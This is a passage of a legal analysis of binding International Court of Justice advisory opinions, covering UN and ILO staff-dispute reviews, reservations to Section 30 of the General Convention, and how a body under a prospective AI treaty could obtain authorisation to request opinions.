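The Court rejected this argument in its 1956 opinion. To establish jurisdiction, the employees only had to show that their complaints had a genuine connection with the terms and regulations they relied on, not that they had a right to renewal. The Director-General had announced in July 1954 that he would offer new contracts to staff who met the required standards and whose services UNESCO needed, and the employees could reasonably argue that this announcement affected their position. Article XII did not allow the Court to consider whether the tribunal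 had then judged their claims correctly, because that was a question about the merits.

The judges found it harder to decide whether they should answer UNESCO. The Court acknowledged that parties normally have equal rights to challenge a judgment and that Article XII gave this right only to the employer. But it found no compelling reason to refuse. The inequality arose before the case reached the Court and did not affect how the judges examined it. The inequality was also "somewhat nominal", since the four employees had won and had nothing to appeal. The Court added that refusing would endanger the system that protected staff.

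Only an organisation could use Article XII, and it would do so only after losing, so every review would concern an employee who had won. That employee could gain nothing from the review and risked losing the award, while an employee who had lost had no remedy. Judges Helge Klaestad and Roberto Córdova disagreed with the majority over this inequality, and Córdova thought it made strict compliance with the basic principles of justice impossible.

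### The three cases from the UN

The UN Development Programme did not renew Mohamed Fasla's contract when it expired at the end of 1969. The UN tribunal awarded him some compensation, but he argued that it had failed to deal with all his claims and had committed fundamental procedural errors. The Committee on Applications sent his case to the Court, which rejected both arguments in 1973.

The second case came closest to the original purpose of Article 11, because it involved a conflict between the tribunal and the General Assembly. Ivor Peter Mortished, an Irish official, retired in Geneva in 1980. Departing staff had been able to claim a repatriation grant without proving that they had moved away, but the Assembly had just begun to require proof. The tribunal held that Mortished had already earned the grant under the earlier rules and awarded him compensation equal to the grant.

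The United States applied for review because it feared that the tribunal had placed its own view above the Assembly's decision. In 1982 the Court found that the tribunal had not erred about the Charter or exceeded its jurisdiction. The tribunal had tried to reconcile the new rule with rights that the employee already had, and retrying the case was not the Court's role. The Assembly thus obtained a judicial answer to its complaint.

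Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the UN Secretariat, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983, and the Secretary-General let his appointment expire that December. The tribunal rejected his claim that the UN had not properly considered him for a permanent post. He applied for review, arguing that the tribunal had not addressed whether the end of his secondment legally prevented his further employment, and that it had misread the Charter's rules on staff independence. In 1987 the Court again upheld the tribunal.

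By October 1994, the Committee on Applications had received 92 applications and sent only these three to the Court. Fasla and Yakimetz had filed their own applications, so the UN procedure gave employees some access. But an application reached the Court only if government representatives voted to send it.

### How could the Court hear both sides?

Article 66 of the Court's Statute allows only states and international organisations to submit statements in advisory proceedings, so the employing organisation could address the Court but the employee could not.

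The Court's predecessor had faced a similar problem in 1935, when it advised on Free City of Danzig decrees that three minority parties had challenged. It accepted written statements from the city's government and the petitioners, but did not let the petitioners speak. Judge Dionisio Anzilotti dissented.

In 1956 the International Court of Justice adopted two remedies, which it used in all five reviews. First, the employee could submit a written statement, but only through the Secretary-General for the UN tribunal, as Article 11 provided, or through the employee's own organisation for the ILO tribunal. Second, the Court held no hearings, because only the employer could have made oral arguments.

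These arrangements made the two sides more equal but also disadvantaged both somewhat. Employees depended on others to forward their documents. Mortished complained of a six-week delay in his communications with the Court. In Fasla's case, the Court's President doubted whether the statement he had received accurately represented Fasla's views, and allowed a corrected version. Fasla also asked for hearings in several letters, without success.

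The Court admitted in 1982 that it was giving up "a very useful procedure". Stephen Schwebel, who dissented in the Yakimetz case, thought oral argument might have resolved some uncertainties about the facts. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then Secretary-General, wrote that the process did "violence to the judicial procedures of the Court" and that any state could upset the arrangement by insisting on its right to make an oral statement.

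Suedi argues that the Court could have done more, by having a neutral official forward both sides' documents and by letting two UN representatives speak at a hearing, one for the organisation and one for the employee. Schwebel had suggested in 1987 that the Secretary-General appoint the employee's lawyer as a special representative. A neutral intermediary would have been a clear improvement and would have needed no change to the Statute. Having a UN representative speak for the UN's opponent would have been more artificial, though probably fairer than letting nobody speak. But neither step would have let an employee start a review under Article XII.

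### The UN abolishes its procedure

Australia, Benin, France and Ireland brought Article 11 before the General Assembly in 1993. In July 1994 the United Nations (1994) published ten replies from governments, including a joint one from the Nordic countries, and none defended the existing procedure.

In their replies, the governments criticised the Committee on Applications most strongly. Its decisions were in effect judicial, but its members were states, and nothing required their representatives to be lawyers. France said geographical solidarity explained some of the committee's votes better than legal logic did. In the Fasla case the Court had found no necessary conflict between a political body of this kind and the requirements of the judicial process, but the governments complained that this particular committee worked badly.

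Several governments also thought the Court was the wrong place for staff disputes, which were unlike the disputes between states that it normally handled. Review added costs and delays and raised false hopes. Ireland had served two terms on the Committee, which allowed none of the many applications it received in that time. Ireland thought the procedure misled employees who had lost before the tribunal into spending time and money on applications that had almost no chance of success.

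France warned against drawing strong conclusions from the Court's record of always upholding the tribunal, because there had been only three cases and the possibility of review might have encouraged the tribunal to respect the law. France still favoured abolishing Article 11, arguing that the tribunal's own record gave sufficient protection and that the existing procedure offered employees no real right of appeal. Argentina also wanted to abolish it but feared that staff would see this as a step backwards unless the UN created a proper second level of court.

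The main disagreement was about whether states should keep a limited right of review. The Secretary-General thought there was an argument for letting them challenge a judgment that exceeded the tribunal's jurisdiction or misapplied the Charter, because governments had a legitimate interest in these constitutional questions. Belgium and Sri Lanka opposed giving this right to states alone. The United Kingdom thought the right was unnecessary, because the Assembly could still request an ordinary advisory opinion or change the staff rules for the future.

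The Assembly deleted Article 11. Its resolution of 11 December 1995, the United Nations' *Review of the Procedure Provided for Under Article 11 of the Statute* (1995), noted that the procedure had "not proved to be a constructive or useful element" in staff disputes. The change applied to judgments the tribunal gave after 1995. The resolution did not mention the inequality between employer and employee, which was less serious in the UN system because staff could apply for review.

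After the Court's review ended, UN staff had no appeal until 2009, although the tribunal could still revise a judgment if a decisive new fact emerged. In 2009 the UN replaced the tribunal with a Dispute Tribunal and an Appeals Tribunal. This gave staff the second level of court that Argentina had wanted, but without involving the International Court of Justice. Either side can now appeal, and the Appeals Tribunal can order interim measures to protect either of them.

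### The case that discredited Article XII

The ILO kept its procedure, but no organisation used it for more than fifty years after the UNESCO case. The next request to the Court arose from a dispute over the job of Ana Teresa Saez García. She worked for the Global Mechanism, which helps raise money for countries affected by desertification. The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN specialised agency, hosted the Mechanism at its headquarters in Rome.

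In December 2005 the Mechanism's managing director decided not to renew her contract, saying that her post was being abolished. IFAD's internal appeals board unanimously recommended in 2007 that she get her job and lost pay back, but IFAD's president refused. She complained to the ILO tribunal, which set aside the refusal in February 2010 and awarded her damages and costs. IFAD's Executive Board then asked the Court whether the judgment was valid.

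IFAD argued that she had worked for the Global Mechanism, not IFAD. The Mechanism had never accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction. In the first of its nine questions, IFAD described her as "a member of the staff of the Global Mechanism", which was the point in dispute. The Court remarked that requesting bodies should put their questions in neutral terms.

The International Court of Justice rejected IFAD's argument in *Judgment No. 2867 of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* (2012). The Mechanism had no legal personality of its own and could not make contracts. Saez García's letters of appointment established an employment relationship with IFAD, which had not objected when she used its internal appeals procedure. The president had not suggested in the memorandum rejecting her appeal that she worked for anybody else. IFAD had not shown a fundamental procedural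 fault either, so the tribunal's judgment stood.

#### An employer that controlled the correspondence

The Court ordered IFAD to forward any statement from Saez García and gave both sides the same deadlines. When her lawyer wrote directly to the Registrar, the Registrar replied that all communications had to go through IFAD. IFAD did not at first pass on some of her communications and failed to tell her promptly about its own procedural requests. It also took 15 months and three requests from the Court to complete the documentary record. IFAD repeatedly asked for hearings, which she opposed and the Court refused. Judge Christopher Greenwood wrote in a separate opinion that IFAD had treated her as "a spectator rather than a participant".

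IFAD said the proceedings did not concern the employee because they dealt only with its agreement with the ILO about the tribunal, to which she was a third party. The Court replied that the real dispute was plainly between IFAD and the employee, who had won a judgment against it. The General Assembly had also not authorised IFAD to ask about its relations with other specialised agencies, so IFAD could not have brought a dispute with the ILO to the Court.

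IFAD also compared the procedure with investment arbitration, in which only the investor can bring a claim against a state. The Court pointed out that the investor's claim resembles the employee's original complaint to the tribunal. Under the main convention on investment arbitration, either side may ask for the arbitrators' award to be annulled.

#### Why the Court answered despite its doubts

Saez García asked the Court to decline the request because the procedure no longer met modern standards of equality. The Court accepted much of her argument. It compared two comments by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. In 1984 the committee had said little about equality before courts, but by 2007 it held that the law must give both sides the same procedural rights unless there are objective and reasonable grounds for a distinction.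 The Court saw no such grounds for a review procedure that favoured the employer.

The Court said it was "not in a position to reform this system" and could only try to make its own proceedings equal. It concluded that both sides had eventually been given adequate and largely equal opportunities to present their cases. It said it was still concerned about unequal access, but it did not find the reasons for refusing to give an opinion compelling enough.

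This was easier to justify because Saez García won. If the Court had ruled for IFAD, she would have lost her award through a review that only her employer could request, and equal deadlines for written statements would not have cured the unfairness. Greenwood called the inequality "a fundamental flaw in the system". Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, who voted for the opinion, went further, arguing in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2012) that individuals should have standing before international tribunals, including the Court.

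### The ILO repeals Article XII

The ILO tribunal had reached a similar conclusion while the Court was still considering the case. In July 2011 it refused IFAD's request to suspend *Judgment No. 2867* until the Court gave its opinion, so the judgment remained enforceable. Only an organisation could use Article XII, so only an organisation would benefit from a suspension, which would make the imbalance worse. A summary of the ruling in *Application for the Suspension of the Execution of Judgment No 2867* (2021) also mentions that a tribunal cannot assess the soundness of its own judgments.

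In a paper for its Governing Body, the ILO (2015) called Article XII "a juridical anachronism" and recommended repealing it. Organisations had used the article only twice in nearly 70 years, and it gave employers a remedy that staff did not have. The paper was mainly about the tribunal's growing workload, but Article XII added almost nothing to that workload, so fairness was the stronger reason for repeal.

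The International Labour Conference deleted Article XII on 7 June 2016. Suedi reports that employers and workers in the ILO supported the change, while the African group of governments wanted to keep some form of review. Two federations of international civil servants strongly opposed the repeal. Their members had never been able to invoke Article XII, and the repeal ended the chance of extending that right to them.

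The ILO might have been able to extend the right to seek review to employees. Suedi argues that amending Article XII would have solved only half the problem, because the Court's own Statute bars individuals. But the UN had let staff seek review for forty years under the same Statute, by having an authorised committee make the request for them. The ILO could have done the same, with a panel of lawyers instead of a political committee, provided that the General Assembly authorised the panel to request opinions. Employees still could not have appeared before the Court, and with only two reviews since 1946, the change was probably not worth the effort.

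The ILO tribunal now reviews its own judgments instead, a practice it had already developed in its case law. The *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization* (1946), as amended in 2016, still makes judgments final, but Article VI now expressly lets the tribunal consider applications for interpretation, execution or review. Both sides can apply. The tribunal grants review only on narrow grounds, such as a new fact or a failure to rule on a claim. This procedure is fairer than Article XII but less independent, because the judges who review a judgment belong to the tribunal that gave it.

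### Opinions that bind people the Court cannot hear

*The Advisory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (1996) argues that an advisory opinion carries more weight than a legal adviser's view partly because of how the Court reaches it. The Court must inform itself properly and give those with an interest in the question a full opportunity to present their case. The paper is by Kenneth Keith, a New Zealand judge who later took part in the IFAD case. A binding opinion needs this safeguard more than an ordinary one, since the people it affects cannot treat it as advice. If they can neither request the opinion nor address the Court, the judges must either refuse to answer or improvise a procedure. The judges improvised in all five staff cases, but by 2012 they were openly uneasy about it.

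A treaty avoids most of this difficulty if its binding-opinion clause covers only disputes between states and international organisations, because both can submit statements under Article 66. In the Malaysian dispute, the Court heard the government but not the plaintiffs, although the opinion undermined their lawsuits. Their exclusion was less troubling than that of an employee whose tribunal judgment was under review, because the plaintiffs could still bring claims against the UN.

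Some opinions will inevitably decide the rights of a particular person or company. For these, a treaty could give both sides the same right to seek a request and have a neutral official forward their statements to the Court. It could also leave the final decision to a tribunal that hears the person directly, as Article 11 partly did. But if the UN tribunal met again, it had to conform to the Court's opinion, whatever the employee argued.

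## Does such a clause remove the need for state consent?

A binding-opinion clause seems to offer a way around the rule that the International Court of Justice can decide a state's disputes only with its consent. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Court can give an advisory opinion about a state's conduct even if that state objects.
2. A treaty clause can oblige states to accept an advisory opinion as decisive.
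3. A treaty can therefore produce binding rulings against states that have never consented to the Court's jurisdiction.

Such a clause does not remove the need for state consent, because the Court can do without consent only when its opinion binds nobody. A state consents to a binding opinion by ratifying the treaty that contains the clause. It gives this consent earlier and in a different form than a state that agrees to take a particular case to the Court, but it is equally free to refuse.

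### Why the argument fails

In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention on the Privileges* (1989), the opinion on Dumitru Mazilu that Romania had opposed, the International Court of Justice explained why it needs no state's consent to give an ordinary advisory opinion. It described such opinions as "advisory, not binding" and quoted its 1950 opinion on the peace treaties, where it had reasoned that no state could therefore prevent it from replying. That reason does not apply when a treaty clause makes the opinion binding.

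The Court added that Section 30 of the General Convention "operates on a different plane" because its purpose is to settle disputes. If the request had relied on that section, the judges would have had to decide whether Romania's reservation blocked the request or only deprived the opinion of its decisive effect. Either way, Romania would have had no duty to accept the answer.

A requesting body can therefore obtain an ordinary opinion without the consent of the state concerned, but a decisive opinion binds only a state that has agreed to the clause.

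In a narrow sense, though, the conclusion is correct. The Court's power to give the opinion comes from the Charter and the Statute, and the state's consent adds only the duty to accept the answer. If a treaty had a binding-opinion clause but no compromissory clause, a government could truthfully tell its parliament that it had not accepted contentious jurisdiction and that no other state could sue it under the treaty. But it would still have promised to accept the Court's answers to questions that others chose, which is probably much of what governments dislike about compulsory jurisdiction.

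The International Court of Justice said that Section 30's sentence on advisory opinions "pursues the same intent" as its sentence on disputes between states.

### What changes when a state consents in advance

States also consent in advance when they accept a compromissory clause. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1923) recognised that a state may consent to the peaceful settlement of its disputes "once and for all" by freely undertaking an obligation. A binding-opinion clause is novel because it lets an international organisation use that consent to start the proceedings, and a majority in one of its organs can vote to do so over the objection of the state concerned.

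Governments had more control over requests for advisory opinions under the League of Nations. The League Council always requested opinions by unanimous vote, according to Crespi Reghizzi's *The International Court of Justice's Advisory Jurisdiction, Dispute Settlement and State Consent* (2021). The states in dispute did not count towards unanimity, but the Council sometimes dropped a proposed request because one of them objected. Seventeen of the Permanent Court's opinions concerned existing disputes between states, and in most of these the states had consented to the referral.

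Even then, states rarely promised beforehand to accept the answer. Crespi Reghizzi counts only two examples: a limited promise by Britain and France about the nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco, and one by Poland and Czechoslovakia in their 1923 border dispute over Jaworzina. Poland and Czechoslovakia told the Council that if the question went to the Court, "everyone would accept its decisions". In both cases the dispute already existed, so the governments knew what they stood to lose, whereas a state that ratifies a standing clause makes its promise before it knows the question.

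#### The *Eastern Carelia* objection

The advance promise in such a clause weakens the main objection to using advisory opinions in disputes, that the Court would be deciding a dispute without one side's consent. The objection dates from the *Eastern Carelia* case of 1923, in which the League Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice about Russia's obligations to Finland over the autonomy of a Russian border region. Russia did not belong to the League and refused to take part. The Permanent Court declined to answer, partly because an answer would have been "substantially equivalent to deciding the dispute".

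Lawyers still disagree about what the decision means. Crespi Reghizzi argues that it turned on Russia's position outside the League, which meant the Council had no power to request the opinion, and points out that the present Court has always answered requests even when a state withheld its consent. Lando regards it as established that the Court must decline a request about the main point of a dispute between two states if one of them has not consented to third-party settlement, though he wants the Court to abandon this rule. *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, concludes that the Court may refuse such a request but has no duty to do so.

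A state that has ratified a binding-opinion clause has agreed to the procedure, so it can hardly raise the objection on any of these readings. Philadelpho Azevedo, a Brazilian judge, took one of the strictest views of consent, but even he left room for such an agreement. In *Separate Opinion by Judge Azevedo* (1950), he argued that the Court should have refused to answer the request on the peace treaties. He warned against turning advisory opinions into "a substitute form of compulsory jurisdiction" and thought it unwise to leave state sovereignty to the "caprice of a simple majority" in any agency that could request an opinion.

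But Azevedo also wrote that if a state agreed to have its dispute settled by an opinion, the proceedings would resemble a case brought by special agreement, and the rules on judges ad hoc would apply. This is close to how Section 30 works. Azevedo might still have wanted more than a general promise in a treaty, since states make a special agreement about an existing dispute. His concern about majorities also remains, because a state that accepts a standing clause gives up control over when an organ will use it.

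A state could still argue that the question falls outside the clause and that it therefore has not consented. Malaysia made a similar argument in 1998, when it said that the Economic and Social Council had asked about more than the actual difference. A request may also concern a state that never joined the treaty, as Russia had never joined the League of Nations. The treaty's parties cannot consent for that state. The opinion would not be decisive for it, and it could ask the Court to use its discretion to refuse the request.

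### Which states have rejected Section 30?

Reservations to Section 30 show how governments responded to a treaty clause that requires this kind of consent. The General Convention had 162 parties in September 2025, according to *Convention sur les privilèges et immunités des Nations Unies*, the official status list in the UN Treaty Collection. Thirteen, or 8 per cent, maintained a reservation to Section 30. China and Russia were the only permanent members of the Security Council that did so.

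| What the state rejects | States |
|---|---|
| Referral to the Court without consent in each case, and the duty to accept an opinion as decisive | Albania, Algeria, Belarus, Qatar, Romania, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Ukraine, Viet Nam |
| Referral to the Court without consent in each case | Indonesia, Nepal |
| Section 30, without further explanation | China |

The Soviet Union made its reservation when it joined in September 1953, and Russia has kept it. Like the Soviet reservation to the 1947 convention on specialised agencies, it requires all parties to consent to each referral. The Soviet Union rejected the Court's "compulsory jurisdiction" and made the reservation "equally applicable" to the sentence on decisive opinions, so it evidently saw decisive opinions as much the same thing as compulsory jurisdiction.

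Belarus and Ukraine, then Soviet republics with their own UN seats, used almost the same words. Algeria, South Africa, Qatar and Saudi Arabia later made similar reservations. China's 1979 reservation is a single sentence stating that the government "has reservations on section 30", so its reasons can only be inferred.

Apart from China, these states do not rule out going to the Court if everyone agrees after a dispute has arisen. They object to agreeing in advance, which is the central feature of a binding-opinion clause. Viet Nam states this objection most plainly. Its text recorded with the UN General Assembly convention treats an opinion under Section 30 as "merely advisory" unless all the parties concerned consent to treat it as decisive.

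#### Withdrawals and newer reservations

Four states have withdrawn their reservations: Bulgaria in August 1989, Hungary in December 1989, Mongolia in July 1990 and Czechoslovakia in April 1991. East Germany, which had joined with a reservation in 1974, ceased to exist in 1990. All five had been Soviet allies. The four withdrew their reservations as communist rule weakened or ended, which suggests that they had changed their minds about international courts in general. Romania never withdrew its reservation, even after the government that had obstructed Mazilu fell.

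Some of the remaining reservations, however, were made well after the Cold War. South Africa made its reservation in 2002, Qatar in 2007 and Saudi Arabia in 2015. By the dates in the UN's list, 22 states have joined the General Convention since the Court gave its opinion against Malaysia in 1999, and only these three rejected Section 30. The numbers are too small to show a trend, but some governments still consider the clause worth refusing. South Africa described its position as provisional, "pending a decision" on the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, but its reservation is still in place more than twenty years later.

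#### The position of the United States

The United States accepted Section 30 in full when it joined the General Convention in 1970. Its reservations cover taxes and national service for its own nationals and permanent residents, and its power to deport people who abuse their privileges of residence. A 1946 United Nations committee report records unanimous approval of the draft, with American reservations only on the same tax and service provisions.

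Earlier, the United States had been much more suspicious of advisory opinions. In January 1926 the Senate agreed that the country could join the Permanent Court, but only if the Court gave no opinion, without American consent, on any dispute in which the United States "has or claims an interest". The Senate was demanding a veto over opinions that would not have been binding. By 1970 the country was willing to accept binding opinions, but only about a treaty on the UN's privileges and immunities, a subject on which it probably expected few serious disputes.

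#### Objections from other states

The United Kingdom objected to reservations by 15 states between 1954 and 1990, using much the same sentence each time. According to the United Nations list, it held that states joining the Convention had no right to make such reservations. It did not object to states whose reservations covered only matters such as tax or military service, so it seems to have considered Section 30 essential to the Convention. Lebanon objected to the Soviet reservation in January 1955. *Privileges and immunities of specialized agencies* lists among the objections a 1980 statement by the Netherlands on China's reservation to the 1947 convention on specialised agencies and on similar reservations by other states.

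These objections had little practical effect. The reserving states remained parties, and the Court avoided the issue in the Mazilu case. The UN's list contains no British objection to the reservations of South Africa, Qatar or Saudi Arabia. The United Kingdom may have changed its policy or just stopped repeating its objection.

### What have states accepted in arms control treaties?

A state that accepts Section 30 usually risks only an adverse ruling on someone's immunity or on the treatment of UN property. Arms control treaties are a better guide to what states will accept when a ruling could affect their security. Three of them allow an organisation's organs to seek an advisory opinion, but none makes the opinion binding.

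| Treaty | When a dispute between parties goes to the Court | Who may request an advisory opinion | Is the opinion binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (1956), Article XVII | When negotiation fails, unless the parties agree on another method | General Conference or Board of Governors | The Statute does not make it so |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XIV | Only by mutual consent | Conference of the States Parties or Executive Council | The Convention does not make it so |
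| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), Article VI | Only by mutual consent | Conference of the States Parties or Executive Council | The Treaty does not make it so |

Each treaty also requires authorisation from the UN General Assembly before these organs can approach the Court.

The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes furthest of the three in providing for lawsuits. The text printed in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974) contains an ordinary compromissory clause, under which any dispute about the Statute that the parties cannot settle by negotiation "shall be referred" to the Court. But the paragraph on advisory opinions contains no promise to accept the Court's answer.

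The IAEA's founders could have copied the promise to accept the Court's opinions as decisive from the General Convention, which was already ten years old. The agency's board did so in 1959, but only in the separate agreement on privileges and immunities. A member that has accepted that agreement must therefore follow the Court's opinion in a disagreement with the IAEA over an inspector's immunity, but an opinion about the Statute's rules on inspections is only advisory. This suggests that governments care about the subject of a decisive opinion at least as much as the procedure.

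The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty were more cautious about the Court. A party to either treaty cannot take another to the Court unless both agree. Both treaties also prohibit reservations to their articles, so a government cannot join and exclude the dispute clause, as Russia and China did with Section 30. This makes consensus harder, because the clause has to be acceptable to the most reluctant state whose participation the others want. By joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia and China accepted that an organ could ask the Court about the treaty against their wishes, so long as they had no duty to follow the answer.

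The absence of a binding-opinion clause does not prove that anyone proposed one and failed. The negotiators also set up inspections and executive councils to deal with suspected violations, and may have thought that a binding ruling from the Court would add little. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, so its dispute clause has not been tested in practice.

### Would states accept binding opinions where they refuse lawsuits?

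The practice of the 1920s gives some reason to think that such a clause removes the need for state consent. States with no obligation to litigate were often willing to let the League Council ask for an opinion on their dispute, and Crespi Reghizzi reports that they almost always accepted the result. In 1937 the Institut de droit international, an association of international lawyers, praised advisory opinions as a way to settle disputes judicially where compulsory arbitration was lacking. It hoped that governments unwilling to use the contentious procedure would ask the Council to request an opinion instead.

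A government might also have good reasons to prefer advisory proceedings to lawsuits. No other state can start them alone, the Court answers a legal question without ordering compensation, and the UN Security Council cannot enforce the opinion under Article 94 of the Charter. A state that fears lawsuits from a rival may worry less about questions from an organ in which it has a vote and its allies may have a majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly supports this view, because its parties required mutual consent for lawsuits but allowed organs to request opinions without it.

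But these examples involve ordinary opinions or promises about a known dispute. The reservations to Section 30 are more direct evidence, because the section provides for both lawsuits and decisive opinions. A government that wanted to refuse lawsuits but accept decisive opinions could have reserved only against the sentence on disputes in general and expressly accepted the rule for differences with the UN. None of the thirteen did this. Ten expressly rejected decisive opinions as well. Indonesia and Nepal did not mention them, but both required consent to each referral, and Nepal's wording covers "any difference" about the Convention, including one with the UN.

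Some of the same governments were rejecting contentious jurisdiction elsewhere at the time. In a joint dissent to the International Court of Justice (1951) opinion on reservations to the Genocide Convention, several judges noted that eight states had proposed reservations by the end of 1950. All eight, including the Soviet Union, had made one about Article IX, which gives the Court compulsory jurisdiction over disputes between the parties. In 1989 the Soviet Union withdrew its reservation to Article IX but kept its reservation to Section 30. By then it was more willing to let other states sue it for genocide than to accept a decisive opinion on UN immunities. This may only reflect neglect of a minor treaty, but one would expect the opposite if states found binding opinions easier to accept than lawsuits.

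States that object on principle to giving consent in advance would therefore probably refuse both lawsuits between states and decisive advisory opinions. An advisory-only clause might attract governments that mainly fear a lawsuit from a hostile neighbour, but it is hard to tell how many there are. The 149 parties with no reservation to Section 30 accepted both routes together. The 1947 convention and the IAEA's privileges agreement also combine them, so neither shows how many states would accept decisive opinions alone. The United States accepted all of Section 30 and China made a reservation to all of it, so it is also unclear whether either of the two leading powers in artificial intelligence would accept decisive opinions alone.

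## Who could ask the Court for an opinion under an AI treaty?

The parties to an AI treaty could promise to accept the Court's opinions as decisive, but only the UN General Assembly could give the treaty's council or secretariat the right to request one. Without the Assembly's authorisation, an AI body would have to persuade another organ, one that already has the right, to put the question to the Court.

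### Why the treaty alone is not enough

Article 65 of the Court's Statute allows requests only from a body authorised "by or in accordance with the Charter". Article 96 of the Charter authorises the General Assembly and the Security Council, and lets the Assembly authorise other UN organs and specialised agencies. The parties to an AI treaty cannot change these rules by agreement among themselves.

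The founders of the World Health Organization (WHO) recognised this limit in its constitution, which lets the organisation request an opinion "upon authorization by the General Assembly". The International Court of Justice's undated guide, *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure*, counts five UN organs and 16 agencies that may request an opinion. The General Assembly requested about 60 per cent of the Court's opinions.

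A treaty also cannot require the Assembly to request an opinion. The Assembly is an organ of the UN, which would not normally be a party to the treaty, and Article 96 leaves the decision to a vote. The parties could promise one another to propose a request and vote for it, but other governments could vote against it.

### How the World Health Organization's request failed

Authorisation does not allow an agency to ask about everything that interests it. In an opinion on a request from the WHO, the International Court of Justice (1996) applied three conditions to requests from specialised agencies:

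- The General Assembly must have authorised the agency to request opinions.
- The request must concern a legal question.
- The question must arise within the scope of the agency's activities.

In May 1993 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members have a vote, had asked whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, "including the WHO Constitution".

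The request met the first two conditions. Some states objected that the question was essentially political, but the Court held that a question with political aspects is still a legal one if judges can answer it by applying the law. The request failed on the third condition.

The WHO's constitution lists 22 functions, none of which expressly concerns the legality of activities that endanger health. The Court accepted that the organisation could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons. But those effects, and the measures the WHO had to take, would be the same whether an attack was lawful or not. The legality of the weapons therefore had too little connection with the WHO's work.

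The World Health Assembly had relied on "primary prevention", the idea that the only way to treat the health effects of nuclear war is to prevent it. The Court replied that the WHO could pursue prevention only through the functions its constitution gave it. Unlike a state, an international organisation has only the powers its founders gave it, expressly or by necessary implication. The Court also held that disarmament and the regulation of armaments belong to the UN itself and are outside the competence of specialised agencies.

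The World Health Assembly had followed its voting rules when it made the request, but a valid vote could not extend the organisation's powers. The UN General Assembly welcomed the request in December 1994, but the Court held that this did not give the WHO the power to make it either. After the WHO had waited almost three years, the Court found by eleven votes to three that it could not give the opinion. According to Oellers-Frahm, this was the only request that the Court had dismissed by 2011.

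The General Assembly had meanwhile asked its own question about the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Assembly may ask about any legal question, so the Court answered this one, on the same day it refused the WHO's request.

An AI body could fail the same test if its tasks under the treaty were to publish safety standards and help governments respond to accidents. It would do this work whether or not a state had used an autonomous weapon lawfully, so the Court would probably not let it ask whether that use was lawful.

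The Court should be much more likely to accept a question about the AI treaty itself. In its 2026 opinion on the right to strike, the International Court of Justice held that the interpretation of a fundamental labour convention "undoubtedly" fell within the ILO's activities. Similarly, an AI body could probably ask whether a government had to let the body's inspectors into a data centre. Its argument would be stronger still if the treaty expressly made it responsible for supervising compliance, because the legality of a party's conduct would then affect what the body had to do.

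### Which routes could an AI body use?

The main routes differ in how often the treaty's parties would need the support of other UN members. The delays below exclude the time the Court takes to answer.

| Route | Votes needed | Who could block it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become a specialised agency | ECOSOC and the General Assembly, once; then only the AI body for each request | A majority in either UN organ | About two years to set up, judging by the WHO |
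| Standing authorisation, as for the IAEA | The General Assembly, once; then only the AI body for each request | A majority in the Assembly | Perhaps a year to set up |
| Case-by-case authorisation, as for the chemical weapons organisation | The AI body and the General Assembly, for every request | A majority in the Assembly, every time | Possibly years to set up, then probably months for each request |
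| Request by the General Assembly | The Assembly, for every request | A majority in the Assembly | From weeks to several years |
| Request by the Security Council | Nine of its 15 members, for every request | Seven members, or possibly one permanent member | Short if the members agree, indefinite if they do not |

ECOSOC decides by a majority of the members voting. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, needs a two-thirds majority for "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority for others. It requested the opinion on nuclear weapons by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. This was slightly less than two thirds of the votes cast, so a simple majority was evidently enough, even on that subject.

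In the first two routes, the AI body decides whether to make each request, so its own voting rule matters more than the UN's. If the treaty required consensus, a state accused of a breach could block every request about its own conduct.

#### Becoming a specialised agency

An organisation becomes a specialised agency through an agreement with ECOSOC that the General Assembly must approve. The WHO's constitution opened for signature in July 1946. The General Assembly approved the WHO's agreement in November 1947, and the World Health Assembly approved it in July 1948. The agreement gave the WHO standing authorisation to request advisory opinions from the Court.

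This status would suit an AI body with economic, social or scientific tasks. It would be less suitable for one dealing with military AI, because the Court has placed the regulation of armaments outside the specialised agencies' competence. The Charter describes their fields as "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related", so a treaty that combined civilian safety rules with limits on weapons would fit only partly within those fields.

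#### A standing authorisation

The IAEA obtained a general authorisation to request advisory opinions without becoming a specialised agency. In its relationship agreement with the IAEA, the UN undertook to "take the necessary action to enable" the agency's General Conference or Board of Governors to seek opinions (IAEA, *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations*, 1959). The UN General Assembly approved the agreement on 14 November 1957 and authorised the requests by a separate resolution that day (UN General Assembly, *Resolutions Adopted without Reference to a Committee*, 1957).

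The agreement shows how the UN can accept a duty that an outside treaty could not impose on it. The UN was a party, and the Assembly had to approve the terms. But the UN's duty was only to enable the IAEA to ask the Court for opinions, not to make any particular request on the IAEA's behalf.

The legal weakness in this precedent is that Article 96 allows the Assembly to authorise only UN organs and specialised agencies, and the IAEA is formally neither. The Court has not considered this problem because the IAEA has never requested an opinion. A President of the International Court of Justice, speaking in a personal capacity, counted the IAEA among 21 bodies with the power to ask, so the authorisation would probably survive a challenge. An AI body that followed the IAEA's example would still depend more on UN practice than on the text of the Charter.

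The IAEA may be the best model for an AI body with inspectors or security functions. It is autonomous but reports to the General Assembly, and it informs the Security Council when questions within the Council's competence arise. The Court's remarks about armaments in the WHO case concerned specialised agencies, so they would not apply directly to a body modelled on the IAEA.

The Assembly could avoid the doubt about Article 96 by creating an AI committee as a UN organ and authorising it to request opinions. In 1955 it did the same for a committee that screened applications for review of judgments in staff disputes. The treaty's parties could send their questions to the AI committee, but the Assembly would decide who sat on it.

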